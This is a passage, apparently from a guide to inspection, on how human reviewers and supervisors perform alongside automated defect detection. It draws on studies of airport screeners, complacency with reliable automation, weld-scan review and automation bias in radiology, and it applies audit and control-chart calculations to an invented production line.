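Half is a pessimistic estimate for a whole line because it comes from the hardest targets in the experiment. It may be realistic for a kind of defect that reviewers find hard to judge.

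### Harder images made both errors worse

Huegli (also spelled Hügli), Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, varied how hard the images were. They tested 100 screeners and analysed the results of 98. The bombs, guns and knives were all hidden inside laptops or other electrical goods, such as kettles and conference phones. One group saw these devices in separate trays, with alarms. A second group had the same alarms but saw the devices inside packed bags. The third group saw trays without alarms. Everyone had up to 15 seconds per image.

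The detection system flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and also raised 34 false alarms, so about one alarm in four was correct. It helped screeners detect more bombs in trays. But they dismissed 42% of the true alarms for trays and 54% for bags, while dismissing 87% and 92% of the false alarms, respectively. For each bomb they let through after an alarm, they avoided searching about six harmless trays or five harmless bags.

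They also missed 60% of the unflagged bombs in trays and 82% of those in bags. Huegli and colleagues attribute these misses to relying too much on the absence of an alarm, which would make them omission errors. The same people also trusted the alarms too little, and both tendencies grew as the task got harder.

The evidence for over-reliance is weaker than the evidence for dismissed alarms. Each screener saw only four unflagged bombs. A bomb inside a laptop in a full bag is hard to see, and nobody searched packed bags without the machine's help, so the experiment can't show how many of those bombs a screener would have missed anyway.

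The reported rates let us estimate what would have happened if every alarm had led to a search. The estimates below assume that screeners would have treated unflagged images the same way.

| Device | Bombs stopped, alarms judged on screen | Bombs stopped, every alarm stands | Harmless images stopped, alarms judged on screen | Harmless images stopped, every alarm stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a tray | 54% | 85% | 9% | 17% |
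| In a bag | 39% | 80% | 3% | 12% |

The machine alone would have stopped 75% of the bombs, so the screeners' judgement reduced detection in both groups. Letting every alarm stand would have added eight or nine searches per 100 harmless images. Huegli and colleagues concluded that bags that trigger an alarm should always go to a secondary search.

### When the alarm marks the wrong place

A machine can also be right to stop an item and wrong about why. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, studied *miscues*, alarms that mark a harmless spot while the real threat lies somewhere else in the image. They tested 112 screeners from one airport and excluded 13 for very low detection or incomplete data, which left 99. (The paper's highlights give 115 participants, but the abstract and the method section both give 112, and only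 that number fits the exclusions.)

The detection system looked only for explosives. It correctly flagged 48 of 64 bombs for every screener and raised 32 wrong alarms. The three groups differed in where those wrong alarms fell:

- on harmless bags only
- only on bags that contained a gun or a knife, but in the wrong place
- half on harmless bags and half on bags with a gun or a knife elsewhere

Screeners in the two groups with miscues missed more knives. The difference was about 8 percentage points, which Huegli and colleagues call small as a statistical effect but substantial for security. Guns are larger and easier to recognise, and the results for them were less clear. Screeners detected between 90% and 93% of bombs in all three groups.

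Screeners may have judged the marked spot harmless and stopped searching. They recognised most of the miscues as wrong alarms, so trust in the machine does not fully explain the knives they missed. The 2022 experiment gives this explanation some support, because it had no misplaced alarms on guns or knives and the machine's help did not reduce detection of these weapons.

The group with mixed errors saw half as many miscues as the group with only miscues, yet it was no better at finding knives. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners could adapt when every wrong alarm meant there was a weapon elsewhere, but not when wrong alarms had no consistent meaning. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly.

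The factory equivalent is the earlier example of the boxed speck of dust and the unmarked gap in the logo. If the reject had stood, the product would still have left the line, though for the wrong reason. Records of how well reviewers judge the marked areas would not show the difference.

### How well this carries over to a factory

Cabin baggage screening differs from most reject review. Cabin screeners look at every bag and search the whole image for several kinds of threat, whether or not there is an alarm. Screeners of hold (checked) baggage have a job closer to that of a factory reviewer. According to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 23* (2020), they see bags that a machine has already flagged and mainly decide whether the flagged object is dangerous. None of the experiments above tested that job, and a reviewer who only has to decide may do better than a screener who also has to search.

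Real threats are also far rarer than defective parts. Airports add images of fake threats to keep screeners alert and to test them, and even then only about 1% to 2% of images contain a real or simulated explosive. At that rate, if a machine flags 86% of explosives and 20% of harmless bags, only about 4% to 8% of its alarms are correct. To collect enough data, the experiments put threats in many more of the images, 24% in the miscue study and 12.5% in the study of difficulty. Huegli and colleagues expect miscues to do more harm at real checkpoints, where threats are rarer, and the cry-wolf effect could be stronger there too.

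Common defects don't necessarily make a factory's situation milder than a checkpoint's. A reviewer of rejects sees only what the model has flagged, so the relevant number is the share of rejects that are truly defective. That share was about 26% in the study of difficulty and 60% in the miscue study, and it is 32% on the invented line. It would be 5% at circuit-board stations with Siemens' upper limit of 95% false calls, which is closer to a real checkpoint than to any of the experiments.

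The largest difference is what happens when a false alarm stands. At an airport, staff search the bag for a few minutes and the passenger gets it back. In a factory that scraps every reject, a good part is lost. The airport results therefore support sending all rejects to a better test, if the factory has one and can afford to run it, but they don't show that a factory should scrap whatever its model rejects. The number of rejects also matters. CASRA considers it feasible for airports to search 5% of all bags without extra staff but calls 20% impractical. The invented line rejects 293 parts in 10,000, or about 3%, which might be few enough to retest.

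All four studies also come from overlapping teams. Adrian Schwaninger co-authored all of them and chairs CASRA, which supplied the images and the simulator for the miscue study. The studies used short simulated sessions, and in the two later ones screeners had 15 seconds per image, while the reviewer on the invented line has an average of 98 seconds. More time might raise *c*, particularly if the reviewer uses it to pick up the part. Results from independent groups or from a factory would help estimate the likely size of the loss outside these conditions.

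### When confirmation is still worth having

Screeners confirmed alarms well when they could recognise the target unaided. In the 2020 experiment, joint detection of ordinary bombs was between 79% and 88%, even with machines that flagged only 21% or 60% of the threats. In the miscue study, the machine flagged 75% of the bombs and the joint rate was at least 90%. Even if those screeners found every unflagged bomb, they would have had to confirm at least 87% of the true alarms to reach that rate. In that study, more of the alarms were correct and the bombs were easier to see, so we can't tell which of the two explains the difference.

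A factory can apply this to each type of defect separately. A reviewer who reliably recognises a double print can confirm rejects for double prints. When reviewers often disagree about a faint defect, the reject should stand or the part should go to another test, because a reviewer is most likely to fall back on guessing how often the model is right in these cases. Confirmation makes sense when good parts are expensive, escaped defects cost little, no better test is available and the reviewer's *c* meets the break-even value.

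Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger (2018) concluded in *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage* that an on-screen alarm resolution protocol, a fixed procedure for judging alarms, could further improve screeners' detection with 3D images. This claim is more modest than the case for automated decisions, and it concerns screeners who already had good images.

Even when alarms stand without human review, people still need to check what the machine accepts. Both CASRA and the miscue study recommend that screeners keep searching for bombs as well as guns and knives, since detection systems miss some bombs that a trained person can see. A factory that stops having people review rejects could use some of their time to audit accepted parts.

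The value of confirmation can also change as the model improves. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, simulated baggage checks at a subway station with machines that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. When the machine gave a simple "danger" or "safe" message, the person and machine together had a *d*′ about 70% higher than the machine alone at 70% accuracy, 41% higher at 80% and 11% higher at 90%. When the most accurate machine gave graded messages instead, such as "warning" and "possible safe", the pair did worse than the machine alone. The participants were 18 students, only six at each accuracy level, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But a factory that introduced confirmation to make up for a weak model has reason to measure the benefit of confirmation again after each major update.

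## Supervising a line that rejects parts by itself

The supervisor of a line that rejects parts by itself has to notice when the model's errors change, find out why, and deal with the parts that have already gone through. Escapes cause most of the difficulty because they leave no trace at the station, while extra false rejects pile up in a bin where anyone can see them.

### The supervisor's routine

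A workable routine has five steps:

1. Watch the reject rate and the distribution of defect scores, and compare both with their normal range.
2. Audit a random sample of accepted parts on a fixed schedule, even on days when the charts look normal.
3. Investigate anything unusual. Look through the latest rejects to see how many are false, check the lens and the lamp, and ask whether the material, the supplier or the software has changed.
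4. If the model is missing defects, stop the line or send its output to manual inspection. Change the threshold only after trying the new setting on parts with known answers, because a lower threshold adds false rejects and does nothing about a dirty lens.
5. Quarantine the parts that the line has accepted since the model last passed a check, and inspect them again.

Factories can easily neglect the fifth step, but stopping the line protects only the parts that haven't reached the camera yet. On the invented line, up to 10,000 parts are in doubt if the model last passed a check at the start of the shift, and about 50,000 if it last passed one five shifts ago. Re-inspecting the parts accepted in one shift would take about 43 hours at 16 seconds each, the pace of the vial inspectors mentioned earlier. Frequent checks are worthwhile partly because they keep the quarantine small.

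### What a reject-rate chart misses

The invented line normally rejects 293 of its 10,000 parts, but this number varies by chance from shift to shift. If every part has the same probability *p* of rejection, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × *p* × (1 − *p*)), or about 17 parts when *p* is 2.93%. A common rule for control charts, which plot a count against its normal range, is to investigate anything more than three standard deviations from the average. On this line, that means investigating any shift with fewer than 243 rejects or more than 343.

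| What changes | Rejects | Distance from average, in standard deviations | Escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 293 | 0 | 5 |
| False-reject rate doubles to 4% | 491 | +11.7 | 5 |
| Detection falls from 95% to 70% | 268 | −1.5 | 30 |
| Detection falls to 70% and false-reject rate rises to 2.25% | 293 | 0 | 30 |
| Process improves and makes 73 defective parts instead of 100 | 268 | −1.5 | 4 |

A doubling of false rejects is obvious on the first day. When detection falls to 70%, six times as many defective parts escape, but the reject count drops by only 25 and stays well inside the chart's normal range. Only about 6% of such shifts would fall below the lower limit, so the chart would take about 17 shifts on average to raise an alarm, with 25 additional escapes in each. Defects come in bursts, so real shifts probably vary more than the formula assumes, which makes the drop even harder to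 see.

Averaging over nine shifts reduces the chance variation to a standard deviation below 6, so a lasting drop of 25 would stand out. But by then the extra defects from nine shifts have left the factory, and the supervisor still can't tell whether the model got worse or the printing process improved. A small rise in false rejects can also cancel out the drop.

The scores are more sensitive to some faults. If a dimming lamp lowered every score by a tenth of a standard deviation, the average over 10,000 parts would move by ten standard errors, because its standard error is only a hundredth of a standard deviation. A new batch of material can also shift the average, so someone should investigate an unusual value before changing the threshold. A new type of defect on 25 parts would barely change the average.

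### How many accepted parts to audit

After detection falls to 70%, the line accepts 9,732 parts, 30 of them defective, so the probability that a randomly chosen one is an escape is *q* = 30 ÷ 9,732, or about 0.31%. The probability of finding no escape in *n* such parts is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this must be no more than 5%:

(1 − *q*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *q*) = −2.996 ÷ −0.00309 ≈ 970

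The audit therefore covers about a tenth of the shift's accepted parts and takes more than four hours at 16 seconds each. The formula treats every draw as independent, so the exact number for a single shift's output is slightly lower, around 925. The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every escape. An auditor who recognises 80% would need to check about 1,210 parts.

Finding one escape doesn't prove that anything has changed, though. Even when the model works normally, the accepted parts include five escapes, and an audit of 970 parts finds at least one in 39% of shifts. A factory could wait for two escapes before it investigates. That cuts false alarms to 9% of normal shifts, but the audit then catches the drop in detection in only 80% of the shifts where it occurs.

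A check that takes less work is to send known defective parts past the camera and count the misses. With 20 such parts, a model that detects 95% of defects misses one on average, and a model that detects 70% misses six. If the supervisor investigates after four or more misses, the worse model will trigger an investigation 89% of the time and the better one less than 2% of the time. However, the 20 parts contain only defects that the factory already knows about. An audit of accepted parts can also find new kinds of defects, and when the factory uses both checks, the audit can be smaller and spread over several shifts.

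### Experiments on watching reliable automation

All of this depends on someone continuing to check a system that is nearly always right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions of a PC flight simulation. They did the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected was constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

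After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a routine with constant reliability detected substantially fewer of its failures than people monitoring one with alternating reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or alternating. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, participants had caught over 70% of malfunctions when they did the monitoring by hand, so the drop came from combining automation with other work.

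Factory supervisors usually have other work to do. Someone who also clears jams, loads trays and answers for two other lines has competing tasks, as did the people who missed failures. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, describes similar evidence from aviation, an analysis of 143 reported incidents in which failure to monitor was the main problem with pilots' awareness, and distraction by another task was the most frequent reason for it. Removing a supervisor's other duties wouldn't fully solve the problem, because attention to a single monitoring task also declines with time.

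Later experiments have mostly agreed with the 1993 result. Singh, Tiwari and Singh trained 120 people without pilot experience on a similar simulation for 30 or 60 minutes, with automation of low, moderate or high reliability. High, unchanging reliability increased complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) reviews eye-tracking studies in which people who missed automation failures looked less at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Two research teams moved that display to the centre of the screen, but this did not eliminate complacency, so a larger dashboard above the line may not help much either.

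*Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, by Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, came closest to the problem of escapes, because its alarm system missed malfunctions but never raised a false alarm. In the study, 65 engineering students did three tasks at once for 30 minutes. One group worked without alarms, and the other four had alarms of different reliability.

| Malfunctions the alarm flagged | Missed malfunctions per 10 minutes | Share of those that people detected |
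|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 5 | 75% |
| 75% | 4 | 71% |
| 87.5% | 2 | 58% |
| 93.75% | 1 | 51% |

Students detected a smaller share of the malfunctions the alarm missed when the alarm was more reliable, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Each group had only about 13 students, and the 51% figure comes from just 39 events. Eye tracking showed a clearer difference, with students who had the two most reliable alarms spending relatively little time looking at the gauges, while those with the least reliable alarm eventually watched them about as much as students without an alarm. The students with the better alarms also underestimated their alarms' reliability, so inflated trust doesn't explain why they looked less.

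Looking less often may have been sensible. Every group with alarms did better overall than the group without, and by the last ten minutes the four groups performed about equally well. Merritt and colleagues similarly note that shifting attention to manual tasks can be rational when an aid is reliable. Whether the shift counts as complacency depends on what a miss costs, and an escape on the invented line may cost €50 or €500.

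Supervisors who see a system fail may become more careful only briefly, or not at all. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, tested this in a driving simulator with a car that drove itself but could hand control back. After a failure, drivers' trust fell at once and then recovered fully. Their monitoring rose when the failure began and fell again as soon as it ended. Gawron reports an older experiment by Riley in which a third of the pilots kept using an automated aid throughout the period when it was failing. A past failure of an inspection system is therefore weak evidence that its supervisors are still checking carefully.

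Researchers have also tried to predict complacency with questionnaires. In a study of 40 students that Gawron describes, those who scored high on a complacency scale were worse at monitoring. Merritt and colleagues developed newer questions with 475 online respondents and found that attitudes to monitoring correlated moderately with how often people said they would check a system in imagined situations. They didn't observe anyone monitoring, so their study is weak support for using such a questionnaire to choose supervisors.

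### Losing track of the process

*Situation awareness* is a person's knowledge of what is happening in the system they control, which they can lose even while awake and at their station. Mica Endsley, who studied it in aviation, divided it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding them and projecting what will happen next. On the printing line, a supervisor might notice that interrupted prints have become more frequent, work out that a printing pad is wearing, and expect it to fail before the end of the shift.

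Researchers call the resulting difficulties *out-of-the-loop* effects. Most of the evidence comes from aviation. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reviews studies in which air traffic controllers who passively watched traffic were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft, slower to answer questions about the traffic, and remembered less of it as it increased. Another experiment found that pilots using more automation, when they didn't need to interact with the system, were more likely to think about unrelated matters than to plan the flight ahead. A factory supervisor who only watches a green light has little reason to keep track of how the process is running.

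It is less certain that more automation always makes people worse at handling failures. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise their earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies. A higher degree of automation (DOA) improved routine performance and reduced workload, but reduced situation awareness and made performance worse when the automation failed. They called this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. Few of the studies used experienced operators in realistic settings.

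Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed crews carrying out procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the expected decline in their handling of failures did not appear.

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had tested the wrong failure. A valve in the plant failed while the automated procedure system kept working, so it could still help the crew deal with the valve. They also objected that awareness was measured by asking which readings were important, since a person can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Only eight crews worked in each arrangement of the conditions, and their own ratings did suggest more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation. Even so, Wickens and colleagues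 accept that the question remains open for real workplaces.

Their first objection is the most useful for inspection. A worn printing pad is like the failed valve, because the model still works and can help the supervisor find the problem. But a smeared lens is a failure of the inspection system, and the nuclear experiment gives no reassurance about failures of that kind.

A field study of railway signallers, *Understanding Is Key*, likewise only partly reproduced the laboratory findings. Signallers who intervened often differed from those who seldom did mainly in how well they understood the automation, and its reliability mattered less. Those who understood and trusted it more were more content to leave it unmonitored. Explaining the model to a supervisor helps them diagnose faults, but it may therefore also lead to less checking unless the audit has a fixed schedule.

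### Losing the skill to inspect

Supervisors may also lose the ability to inspect parts themselves. Gawron cites a list by Kaber and Endsley that includes decay of manual control skill among the effects of being out of the loop, and *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* also lists loss of manual skill. Neither review measures how fast the skill declines, and controlling an aircraft takes different skills from telling a reflection from missing pigment. The evidence that inspectors lose skill is therefore much weaker than the evidence that people look away from reliable automation.

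The possibility is still worth planning for, because the supervisor needs inspection skill to audit accepted parts and to take over when the model fails. If an auditor came to recognise only 60% of escapes instead of 80%, the audit would need about 1,620 parts instead of 1,210 to have a 95% chance of finding one. Regular audits with the part in hand may help preserve this skill by giving the supervisor practice. They contain few defects, though, so a factory should add known defective parts for training.

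### What recent factory work proposes

Recent research on factory inspection focuses more on the design of supervisors' tools than on how well supervisors perform. Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed proposal in *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*. Over two years, they held workshops and interviews with technology suppliers and manufacturers in fields such as cars, aerospace and coatings. In their model, software monitors production continuously and stores each of the AI's decisions with its time and, ideally, a confidence score. A person inspects the results after an alert or whenever they choose.

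The supervisor would start with an overview of trends and unusual results, then open individual samples to confirm or override the model's label. Oppermann and colleagues suggest a timeline that marks people's corrections beside anomalies found by the system, which could show the supervisor, for example, whether mistakes recur at regular intervals. The interface would also keep a record of past cases and corrective actions. This record matters to them because they worry about *deskilling*, in which workers grow dependent on the model and gradually lose the ability to question its decisions and diagnose faults.

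This is a position paper, and they plan to build and evaluate prototypes later. The timeline would make overrides easier to study and is a sensible feature to request from a supplier. However, on-demand inspection may not catch a new defect that the model misses. The model may raise no alert, and the experiments on complacency suggest that people with other work to do will seldom look unprompted. A fixed audit would fill this gap.

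Vision Systems Design's *Balancing Autonomy and Human Oversight in Manufacturing AI* is a podcast interview with Dijam Panigrahi, co-founder of the spatial-AI company GridRaster. He divides decisions into those that need a person, those where the system has limited autonomy and those it can make alone, based mainly on how serious a mistake would be. He would let a system check aircraft seats for tears by itself, since a missed tear means an unhappy passenger, but would keep a person in the loop for a missing rivet. He also says that operators have become bottlenecks because they can't keep up with the AI's output.

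This is a vendor's opinion, offered without test results. It is reasonable to sort decisions by how serious a miss would be, but a human reviewer only helps with the rivet if they search for missing rivets instead of just confirming what the system has flagged.

### When supervision is the stronger arrangement

Supervision suits fast lines because the audit sample doesn't have to grow with output. Its size depends on the share of accepted parts that are defective, so 970 parts are enough for a shift of 10,000 parts or of 144,000, which is what a machine produces in eight hours at 300 parts a minute. At the hypothetical line's reject rate, that machine would send a reviewer about nine rejects a minute, or one every seven seconds. At that speed, the reviewer may start confirming rejects without checking them.

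Supervision also deals better with systematic faults. If a smeared lens doubles the false rejects, a reviewer has to clear 198 more good parts every shift and may come to regard this as normal. A supervisor who looks at the rejects together can see the same mark in the same corner of each image and clean the lens. A fall in detection is more important, and a reviewer of rejects can't see it at all. A supervisor can do little about isolated mistakes, such as a good part rejected for a single speck of dust, so if the parts are expensive, the factory may still want someone to check the rejects.

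Supervision is nominal for escapes, however closely the person watches the screen, unless accepted parts are audited or the system is regularly tested with known defects. It is also nominal if the supervisor can see a problem but has no authority to stop the line. On the invented line, each hour spent waiting for a production manager's permission lets through about three more defective parts, which would cost roughly €1,500 at €500 each. The supervisor also needs the authority to quarantine parts, since the escapes may already be on a pallet that someone wants to ship.

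A factory can check much of this in its own records, which should show how many accepted parts someone examined last month, the results, and who last stopped the line because of the model. A line that has never stopped may have a good model, so the dates and results of the audits are better evidence than the number of stops.

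## How reviewers respond when the machine is wrong

Reviewers accept many of a machine's wrong verdicts even though, unlike supervisors, who can miss errors by not looking, they see each verdict on the screen and have the job of questioning it. The test closest to product inspection, apart from a Siemens factory experiment on explanations described in the next section, comes from Germany's Federal Institute for Materials Research and Testing (BAM). Other evidence comes from radiology and a simulated control room.

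### Checking software that reads weld scans

Non-destructive testing looks for flaws in a component without cutting it open. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, studied the inspection of welds on canisters used to dispose of spent nuclear fuel. A probe scans the weld with eddy currents, and software lists the position and size of each suspicious spot, called an indication. An inspector then checks and signs the list.

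Bertović gave each of 70 trainee inspectors seven scans containing 36 indications of real defects, together with report sheets that supposedly came from inspection software. She had prepared the sheets herself and planted seven errors in them. The trainees had half an hour of training and could enlarge and measure any spot. She excluded two trainees because they changed almost every size on the sheets, and analysed the other 68.

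| Planted error | Number planted | Accepted on average | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect left off the list | 3 | 1.75 | 58% |
| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 | 49% |
| Harmless spot listed as a defect | 2 | 1.07 | 54% |
| All errors | 7 | 3.79 | 54% |

Accepting an incomplete list is an omission error, and accepting a wrong size or a false alarm is a commission error. Every trainee accepted at least one planted error.

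Screen recordings of 44 trainees showed that about 57% enlarged every indication and 39% measured every one. Trainees who accepted two or three of the missing defects had enlarged and measured fewer indications than those who accepted one or none. The difference was very large for enlarging (Cohen's *d* = 1.56) and smaller for measuring (*d* = 0.66). Cohen's *d* is the gap between two group averages in standard deviations, and 0.8 counts as large. Trainees who accepted more commission errors had also enlarged fewer indications (*d* = 0.63), but they had measured about as often as the others, so some of them probably took a measurement and accepted the wrong entry anyway.

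Trainees who found their first error among the first seven indications accepted an average of 2.86 of the seven planted errors, against 4.12 for those who found it later. Bertović thinks the early discovery made them trust the software less, but part of the gap may have other causes. The first planted error always appeared by the tenth indication, so trainees who found their first error late had often already accepted an earlier one. Careful trainees would also find errors sooner and find more of them.

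Willingness to take risks may matter a little. Trainees who described themselves as unwilling to take risks accepted an average of 2.41 of the four commission errors, compared with 1.66 for those who were more willing, perhaps because overruling the software felt riskier. The two groups didn't differ in omission errors, and the questionnaire's items were only moderately consistent with one another.

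### Correct results that the trainees changed

Fifty-two of the 68 trainees (76%) also altered at least one correct entry, usually a size. About 71% of all the trainees changed a correct size to a wrong one, and 15% removed a real defect from the list.

| | Software alone | Software and trainee |
|---|---|---|
| Defects detected | 91% | 94% |
| Detected defects with the correct size | 94% | 86% |
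| Wrong sizes per person | 2 | 4.8 |

Review therefore improved detection and made sizing worse. How often reviewers accepted wrong results was almost unrelated to how often they altered correct ones (*r* = −0.09), so a reviewer who rejects the machine's wrong results may still change its correct ones. No one accepted fewer than one planted error, and the eleven trainees who accepted only one all altered correct results too.

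The sizing changes are weak evidence of disuse, since Bertović suspects that many trainees misunderstood the task. They had to leave out pixels that touched an indication only diagonally, and each indication had its own brightness cut-off, which a spreadsheet calculated. Someone who typed a value into the wrong sheet would get a wrong size even if they trusted the software. The changes are still good evidence that a reviewer can introduce errors into correct output.

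The detection figures are more useful for judging rejects. The trainees kept about 99% of the correct detections they saw but removed only 46% of the false alarms. The invented line rejects 95 defective and 198 good parts, so a reviewer with those rates would recover about 92 good parts and release one defective part. That is a much better result than the factory would get from reviewers who performed like the airport screeners, who dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives.

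Of the 35 defects on the trainees' lists, 33 were real, a positive predictive value of 94%. The value for the screeners' typical machine was about 30%. The invented line, at 32%, is much closer to the screeners' machine, so the cry-wolf effect may lead its reviewer to release more of the correctly rejected items than the trainees did.

The experiment has other limits. The trainees had never evaluated scan data and used simplified software. About 18% of the results contained an error, and all three types appeared together, which Bertović considers unlikely with a well-designed aid. No group evaluated the scans without a list.

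### How much of the error does the machine cause?

Nobody can tell how many of the accepted errors were due to automation bias, because the weld scan study had no control group of reviewers who couldn't see the machine's verdicts. The machine's contribution is the share of its wrong verdicts that reviewers accept, minus the share of the same cases where they would make the same mistake without seeing the verdict. The trainees accepted 54% of the wrong verdicts, but the second share is unknown. Some trainees would have overlooked some of the missing defects without the machine's results too. Bertović left out the control group because earlier studies had already found automation bias, notably in mammography.

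The sheet might have had the same influence if a colleague had filled it in. In another of her experiments, participants checked results that supposedly came from a human inspector. They too improved on the detection rate they were given, and hearing that the inspector was very experienced made no difference. Neither experiment had an unaided group, so together they can't separate trust in a machine from the effect of starting with someone else's answer.

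Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to run the simulated life-support system of a space capsule and find the cause of its faults. Forty-two students then received an automatic diagnosis of each fault, and 14 worked without one. The diagnoses were correct until the last fault in the fourth block of work. Up to that point, the aid raised correct diagnoses to nearly 100%, against 91% for the students who worked alone. It then gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students (43%) followed it, although the instructions had warned them to check. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 identified that fault correctly, so the wrong advice accounts for roughly 36 percentage points of error.

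In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists look for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, on 20 scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI system's marks and once without. On ten of the scans, the system had marked something harmless, such as a loop in a vessel.

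Three of the nine readers were trainees with a year or less of experience in reading brain scans. They expressed at least some suspicion in 23 of 30 ratings with the system's false marks, and in 11 of 30 ratings of the same places without them. The marks therefore added 12 suspicious ratings, and a study of only the assisted readings would have overstated their effect by nearly a factor of two. The trainees also recommended follow-up MRI scans 21 times with the marks and nine times without them.

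Professional pilots have shown a similar effect. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulator study by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist.

| People and error | With the machine's output | Without it | Difference |
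|---|---|---|---|
| Students, wrong diagnosis (Manzey and colleagues) | 43% | 7% | 36 points |
| Pilots, wrong engine shut down (Mosier and colleagues) | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| Trainee radiologists, suspicion of a harmless spot (Kim and colleagues) | 77% | 37% | 40 points |
| Board-certified radiologists, same error | 53% | 40% | 13 points, not significant |
| Board-certified neuroradiologists, same error | 37% | 37% | 0 |
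| Trainee inspectors, planted errors accepted (Bertović) | 54% | not measured | unknown |

The rows measure different things, since a suspicion is milder than a wrong diagnosis, and some of the groups were very small.

A study can also report a large drop in accuracy without this comparison. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in radiology. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image is. Each image came with a suggestion supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

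| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-point drop among the inexperienced radiologists is the difference between their results with right advice and with wrong advice. Part of it probably comes from the help the right suggestions gave, so it is not an estimate of *a* − *u*. To measure that, the radiologists would have had to rate the same 12 images without any suggestion.

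Comparing people's results with and without the machine can also show whether it helps more than it harms. In the aneurysm study, the trainees found 69% of the aneurysms alone and all of them with the system. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66%, but with so few cases this could be chance. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) reports that after people reading X-ray images saw the AI's decision and a heat map, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Students' accuracy rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6.

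On those figures, the feedback helps students overall if the AI is wrong in fewer than about 58% of cases, because 13.0 ÷ (13.0 + 9.6) ≈ 0.58. Most diagnostic systems would have an error rate well below that. But a reviewer may see only the model's rejects, and on the invented line 68% of those are wrong. If the students' figures held there, showing the verdict would lower accuracy by about two points. They probably wouldn't hold exactly, since people learn to discount a source that is usually wrong, but a factory shouldn't assume that a model which helps on all parts also helps the person checking its rejects.

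### Three routes to a wrong confirmation

In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues investigated why people follow wrong advice. They gave 88 students the same kind of task, stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had checked and seen. Eleven had followed the advice, by three routes:

- Six had not opened all the readings they needed to test the diagnosis.
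- Four had opened every reading but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis, followed it regardless, and could give no clear reason.

Manzey and colleagues call the second route "looking-but-not-seeing". Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four had similar gaps in memory, so forgetting alone is an unlikely explanation. Eleven people are too few to show how common each route is. The first experiment gives similar evidence, however, since 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong advice had opened everything they needed.

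At the printing line, a reviewer on the first route confirms a reject from the list without opening the image. On the second, the reviewer opens the image and looks at the box for the usual two seconds, but couldn't say afterwards whether the logo had a gap. On the third, the reviewer recognises a reflection but confirms the reject because the model is normally right.

A log of opened images would show only the first of these, but viewing times may show more. In the first experiment, students who caught the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it took their usual time. A reviewer who never slows down for a wrong verdict may not be taking in the image, though an expert could also recognise a false reject at a glance.

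Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two types of automation bias. In *weak* automation bias, a person follows the machine without consulting readily available evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues associate this type with negligence. In *strong* automation bias, the person knows about the contrary evidence but defers to the machine anyway. Looking without seeing, in which the person consults the evidence but doesn't become aware of what it means, fits neither type well. A factory that treats every wrong confirmation as negligence would blame some reviewers who had followed the full procedure.

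They also argue that an error counts as automation bias only if evidence against the machine's decision was available. When a photograph makes a reflection look like missing pigment, a reviewer who agrees with the model has made an ordinary mistake. They exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload too.

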